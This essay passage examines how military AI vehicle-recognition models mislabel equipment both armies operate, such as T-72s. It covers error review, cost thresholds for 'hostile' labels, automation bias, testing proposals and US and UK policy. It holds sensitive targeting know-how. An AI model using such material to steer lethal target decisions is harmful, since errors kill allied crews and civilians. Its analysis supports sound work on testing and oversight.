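In this invented example, reviewers examine the 30 errors from the test of 1,000 vehicles. They have the images, the training records and a list of the vehicles each side operates. They answer five questions.

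1. What do the errors have in common? Twenty of the 30 are friendly T-72s, and 16 of those come from one drone with a poor camera. Blur is therefore a possible cause. But the same drone also filmed 50 friendly Leopard 2s, and the model labelled 49 of them correctly. The type of vehicle explains the errors better than the camera does.
2. What evidence did the model use? Saliency maps highlight the hull and turret. In eight of the images, a friendly marking is visible. The reviewers erase it, and the probability of "hostile" barely changes, so the model is probably ignoring the marking.
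3. Could that evidence bear on allegiance? Both armies operate the same version of the T-72, and a tank expert finds no consistent difference between their hulls. The training records show 1,500 images of T-72s, all of them hostile. The model has learned which army's T-72s the developers had pictures of.
4. Which untested situations share the cause? The training images of BMP-1s were also all hostile, and an ally operates BMP-1s. The images of Leopards were all friendly, and the enemy has captured some. The cause could therefore produce errors in both directions.
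5. What result would show that the reviewers are wrong? They write down a prediction that the model will label at least eight of ten allied BMP-1s hostile and at least eight of ten captured Leopards friendly.

Suppose the testers then film these vehicles, and the model labels nine of the BMP-1s hostile but only four of the Leopards friendly. The explanation fits the BMP-1 results but not the Leopard results. The reviewers look again and find that the enemy has repainted most of its captured Leopards in the colours of its T-90s, and that the four labelled friendly still have their old paint. The model may be using paint as well as shape, and the reviewers can test this new hypothesis with matched pairs that differ only in paint.

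Stopping at the first question and blaming the blur might have led the army to buy better cameras. The model would then have recognised the friendly T-72s more clearly but still labelled them hostile.

### Can anyone check the reviewers?

One objection to these judgements is that they depend on opinion. Alblas and colleagues concede that their assessment of the clusters was open to subjectivity and bias. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, three students looked at each group of images. Of the groups that software had assembled, all three students gave the same explanation for only 25% and three different explanations for 30%.

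The objection is a good reason to test a reviewer's explanation before accepting it. Written predictions are the best safeguard because a new test can prove them wrong, as with the captured Leopards. The reviewers have to write their predictions down before they see the results, or they may adjust the explanation to fit. Three different explanations are then less of a problem, since the testers can check all three.

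Blind review reduces the influence of expectations. The students did not know whether software or chance had assembled the images, so the 35% for random errors is a fair baseline. Army reviewers could likewise work without knowing which vehicles the developers suspect. They could also try to sort T-72 images by army with the labels hidden. If tank experts get about half right and the model gets nearly all right, the model may be using a difference in the footage that people do not notice.

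The test team can estimate how many faults the reviewers miss by training some models with a deliberate shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and mixing them with sound ones. The team then records the share of faulty models that the reviewers catch and the share of sound ones that they wrongly reject. Even if the reviewers catch all ten planted faults, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is 26%. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

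Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure. Suppose two reviewers separately sort 100 errors into those that shared equipment caused and those with another cause, and they agree on 80. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 80% of the errors and each blames shared equipment for half of them, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

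The correction matters most when one cause is rare. Suppose each reviewer blames shared equipment for only 10 of the 100 errors, and they again agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. The reviewers blame shared equipment for two different sets of 10 errors, with no overlap, and agree only on the 80 errors that neither blames on it.

Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two officers who both believe that only the enemy has T-72s might agree that the camera was to blame for all 20 friendly T-72s that the model labelled hostile.

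## What should follow if a system cannot tell the sides apart?

If a model labels every T-72 hostile and the two armies' T-72s look the same, retraining it on more pictures will not fix the problem. The army does not have to scrap the system, though, because software that finds tanks and correctly identifies their type is useful to an analyst even if it cannot tell whose they are.

The smallest change is to report the type and leave the allegiance unknown. Users may then assume an allegiance themselves, as the soldiers in Germany did when they took any Soviet-pattern vehicle to be hostile. Displaying "T-72, operated by both sides here" instead of "T-72" would make this less likely.

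The system could also keep labelling types that only one side has and leave shared types unlabelled, or label a shared type only when it has independent evidence, such as a friendly position report. Another option is to restrict where soldiers use the system. The label "hostile" may be accurate enough for counting tanks far behind enemy lines, where no friendly T-72 could be, but it is not accurate enough near a front line where the two armies mix.

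When the system abstains, people must examine the vehicles themselves. At two minutes each, 1,000 T-72s would take about 33 hours, and armies buy this software to avoid such work. But in some cases the army should not field the system at all, for example if the display cannot show "unknown", or if the model would steer a weapon that has lost contact with its operators and has no other evidence of which side a vehicle belongs to.

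### When is the label "hostile" worth the risk?

The choice between labelling and abstaining depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a tank is hostile, given all the available evidence. Labelling it hostile does harm if it is friendly, and withholding the label does harm if it is hostile. If the first mistake costs C and the second costs W, the expected costs are

label "hostile": (1 − p) · C

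withhold the label: p · W

The label is justified only if the first is smaller than the second, which means that

p > C / (C + W)

If labelling a friendly tank hostile is 99 times as harmful as wrongly withholding the label, p, the probability that the tank is hostile, must be above 99% to justify the label. In the sector with 300 hostile and 700 friendly T-72s, p stays at 30% because the signature is the same on both sides. If a wrongly withheld label counts as 1 unit of harm, labelling one of these tanks hostile has an expected harm of 0.7 × 99, or 69.3, compared with 0.3 for withholding the label.

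An observer would need other evidence to justify labeling the tank hostile. The last column of the table shows how many times more probable that evidence must be if the tank is hostile than if it is friendly.

| Cost of a friendly-as-hostile error, relative to wrongly withholding the label | Probability needed for "hostile" | Strength of evidence needed in this sector |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.3 times |
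| 9 times | 90% | 21 times |
| 99 times | 99% | 231 times |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 2,331 times |

Evidence that strong is hard to find. If 90% of friendly tanks answer an IFF query and no hostile ones do, a hostile tank is ten times as likely as a friendly one not to answer. At close range, a hostile tank was 4.9 times as likely to have no visible friendly marking. If the two signs are independent, their combined ratio is 49, which raises the probability of "hostile" from 30% to about 95%. That would justify the label in the second row of the table but not in the third.

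The label "friendly" is easier to support, because a visible marking raises the probability that a tank is friendly from 70% to about 99%. A cautious system in this sector would therefore label many tanks "friendly" and nearly all the others "unknown".

The rule does not determine how much weight each error should get. A commander who thought missing a hostile tank was three times as bad as attacking a friendly one would have a threshold of 25%, so he would label every tank in the sector hostile. Writing the weights down at least lets his superiors see that choice and overrule it.

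The rule also depends on a good estimate of the base rate. Suppose an army believes that 99.5% of the T-72s in another sector are hostile. For every 1,000 tanks, labelling them all hostile would then carry a penalty of 5 × 99, or 495, against 995 for withholding the label. If the true share is 97%, the penalties are 2,970 for labelling and 970 for withholding, so an error of 2.5 percentage points in the estimate reverses the right decision.

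### Does a human decision solve the problem?

Armies often answer such worries by saying that a person makes the final decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that officials approved in April. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

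A person checking the model's output can correct it only if they have information the model lacks. The drone's picture of a T-72 is not enough, but a radio call to the neighbouring unit might be, as might knowing that a Czech battalion arrived yesterday.

He also has to use that information. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and neglect evidence against it. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), one of the more common objections to decision-support software is that it will make such biases worse.

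In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), more than 500 people in total judged from briefly shown images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot, physically present or on a screen, then gave a randomly chosen answer. When its answer differed from theirs, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

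In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were not soldiers doing their usual jobs, so the size of the effect may differ in a command post. Still, the greater bias among people who knew a little suggests that a short introduction to AI might leave operators more trusting than before.

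The number of errors that human review catches depends on both the information operators have and how often they check it. Suppose a model labels all 700 friendly T-72s in a sector hostile, and the operators have a list that would identify 90% of them as friendly. If they check the list every time, 70 friendly tanks remain labelled hostile. If they check it half the time, 385 do. If they trust the model and never check, all 700 do, even though a human approved every label.

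Operators can also trust a system too little. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that people have both over-trusted military automation and rejected good advice from it. If operators learn that the model is useless on T-72s, they may start ignoring its labels for T-90s, which could be accurate. Having the model abstain on shared types would help with this too, because its remaining labels would be more reliable.

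### Ruzic's four proposals

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, makes the most specific proposals on this problem in the December 2025 Small Wars Journal commentary in which he imagined a coalition T-72 labelled hostile with 89% confidence. In his main scenario, also hypothetical, software labels a convoy hostile with 92% confidence and operators approve a strike. At the last moment, intelligence staff recognise the convoy as unmarked vehicles that an ally acquired during the fighting. The article contains no evidence that this has happened.

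Ruzic first wants red teams that include coalition liaison officers and have the power to block deployment. He writes that programme managers can currently acknowledge a red team's findings, declare the risk acceptable and field the system anyway. A veto would stop that. But a good red team can make almost any model fail once, so the army would have to decide beforehand which failures, and how many, are enough to block a system.

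His second proposal, the most relevant to shared platforms, would require a system to pass trials with vehicles from NATO members, other partners and captured stock before it leaves controlled testing, including trials with poor sensor data and no communications. These trials would expose a model that labels every T-72 hostile but would not fix it, so accreditation rules should let a system pass by abstaining when it cannot tell the sides apart. Otherwise the rules would pressure developers to find some difference in the test footage, which might not hold outside the tests.

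The third proposal would require contractors to document where their training data came from and how they selected it. It would also require systems to keep permanent logs of what the sensors and model received. Without these logs, investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad label or a human mistake caused an attack.

Ruzic's fourth proposal would give commanders in the field clear authority to switch a system off, along with a manual procedure to fall back on. He suggests using this authority when a model produces erratic outputs. But a model that labels every T-72 hostile is consistent, and it would keep applying that label after an ally's T-72s arrived. The commander would need to switch off its T-72 labels because the allied tanks had arrived, without waiting for the outputs to become erratic.

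He also wants displays to show the uncertainty in a confidence score, for example "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". That could mislead operators in this case, because the T-72 model would show almost no calibration error if developers measured the error on data like the training set. His suggestion that displays list which signatures nobody has verified is better, because an operator who read "no tests on friendly T-72s" would know what is wrong.

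Ruzic argues that the Pentagon already has suitable principles but lacks enforcement. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog for the US Congress, gives him some support. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

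The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent 300, but the survey does show that Ruzic's worry applies to real projects.

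### Would this take too long?

An army at war may object that the enemy will keep fighting during the months that red-teaming and accreditation take. A system that helps soldiers find enemy tanks could save lives in that time.

Ruzic replies that skipping the tests would be slower, because testing takes weeks, whereas an attack on an ally could halt operations for months and damage trust for years. His only precedent is from 2003, when a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. He writes that the subsequent reviews of Patriot deployments caused friction in the coalition that took months to resolve. He gives no data on how long tests take or how often untested systems cause such pauses.

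Without those figures, his reply is plausible but unproven. Suppose that testing takes six weeks and that an incident would halt operations for 26 weeks. Testing would then save time on average if it lowered the chance of an incident by more than 6/26, or about 23 percentage points. That is a large reduction, and for many systems the chance of an incident may be lower than 23% even without testing. The better argument for testing is that it may prevent deaths, but a delay can also cause deaths, and Ruzic does not compare the two.

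Browne and Bailey concede that building statistical confidence in a system may take thousands of simulated cases, which costs money and slows deployment. They consider the delay worthwhile because failure in combat could have such serious consequences, but they don't measure how long the delay would be.

The first tests for equipment that both sides use are short, because they need only a list of allied vehicles and film of a few friendly T-72s. The objection that testing takes too long is stronger against the long trials needed to show that a system rarely makes mistakes. An army in a hurry could postpone those trials and field the system with allegiance labels switched off for shared types.

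### What the rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires review before development, realistic testing and, according to DefenseScoop (2023), designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for still allowing waivers of some senior reviews and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

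The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, but a recognition model may influence that selection. If software wrongly labels a Czech T-72 hostile and an operator then selects it as a target, the missile fired at it may still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on the operator's selection and the error came earlier.

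The 2012 version had a similar problem with mistakes. Its definition of an "unintended engagement", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". This is broad enough to include friendly forces. But an operator whom the software has misled does intend to hit the tank on his screen, and is mistaken only about which side it belongs to.

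*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. It adds that treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as itself a weapon system would require a new definition. Tan (2026) discusses the same dispute over terms in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending. No replacement appears to have been published, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

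Definitions matter partly because programmes have to recognise that a rule applies to them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the US government, describes how a Pentagon AI office once asked weapons programmes to report whether they involved AI. None replied, although the office's own count of such programmes was several hundred. The study notes that budgets or politics may have influenced this.

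British policy uses similar language. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a Ministry of Defence policy paper of June 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that turns its principles into requirements for projects. Neither the American phrase nor the British one specifies what the human must be able to see, although this determines whether human involvement helps when both sides use identical tanks.

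International law, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military and not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. The United Kingdom is bound by the protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but its directive requires operators to follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

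The duty to verify exists to protect civilians, so it does little for a friendly tank crew. A gunner who mistakes an ally's T-72 for an enemy's has still fired at a military vehicle. The allied crew depends mainly on the rules of engagement and safety procedures of the gunner's own army.

The legal duty matters much more for the driver of a pickup, who may be a civilian. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) imagines a convoy of identical commercial pickups of a kind used by both civilians and irregular fighters. He proposes testing a system on thousands of such scenarios to validate that it can distinguish military targets from civilian vehicles with extremely high confidence. Callahan works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in AI testing. If the pickups and everything else the system can observe are the same for civilians and fighters,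 no number of scenarios will produce that confidence. The tests could still show that the system should abstain.

A treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely to settle these questions soon. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that a conference of more than 120 countries in Geneva ended in November 2026 without binding rules. Nearly 100 of them wanted such rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may be optional.

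### Fielding in stages and testing again

An army can start with the least dangerous use of a system and add others as evidence accumulates. Porter and colleagues recommend this for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare it to training hospital doctors, who learn all the skills but at first practise only the less risky ones under supervision. The system would do its safest task in the field while recording what it would have done with more dangerous powers. If those records showed that it was competent, the army would give it riskier tasks and less supervision.

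A recognition system could begin by finding vehicles and later name their types. Then it might use markings and radio replies to confirm which vehicles are friendly. Meanwhile, it would record "hostile" labels but keep them hidden, and testers would compare them with what they later learned about each vehicle.

The system should earn each promotion separately for each type of vehicle. Six months of correct hidden labels would be poor evidence about friendly T-72s if none had passed in front of the camera. In a war where only the enemy has T-90s, a system might reasonably progress to labelling them hostile while still labelling T-72s "unknown" as long as it has only images.

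A promotion can also become out of date. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready when an army deployed it can become "un-ready" later, for example after retraining or because its performance drifts. When both sides use the same tank, this can happen without any change to the model or the tanks. Suppose a sector contains 400 hostile T-72s and no friendly ones, and the army requires 99% certainty. The base rate alone justifies the label "hostile". If an ally brings five T-72s, the hostile share falls to 400/405, or 98.8%, and the base rate alone no longer justifies the label.

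Testers should test the system again whenever the operators of a type change, whether because of a new ally, a delivery of exported tanks or a capture. They should first recalculate the base rate, which needs no images. If the new owner has repainted or modified the tanks, or either army has changed its markings, testers also need new footage to measure the error rates again. Until they finish, the system can report "T-72" and mark the side as unknown.

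Somebody has to tell the testers when an ally arrives with equipment that the enemy also uses. A liaison officer or the headquarters that tracks friendly units will usually know first, but they may not realise that five more tanks matter for the software. The army could make one named officer responsible for the list of shared types, with the authority to switch off the labels for any type on it.
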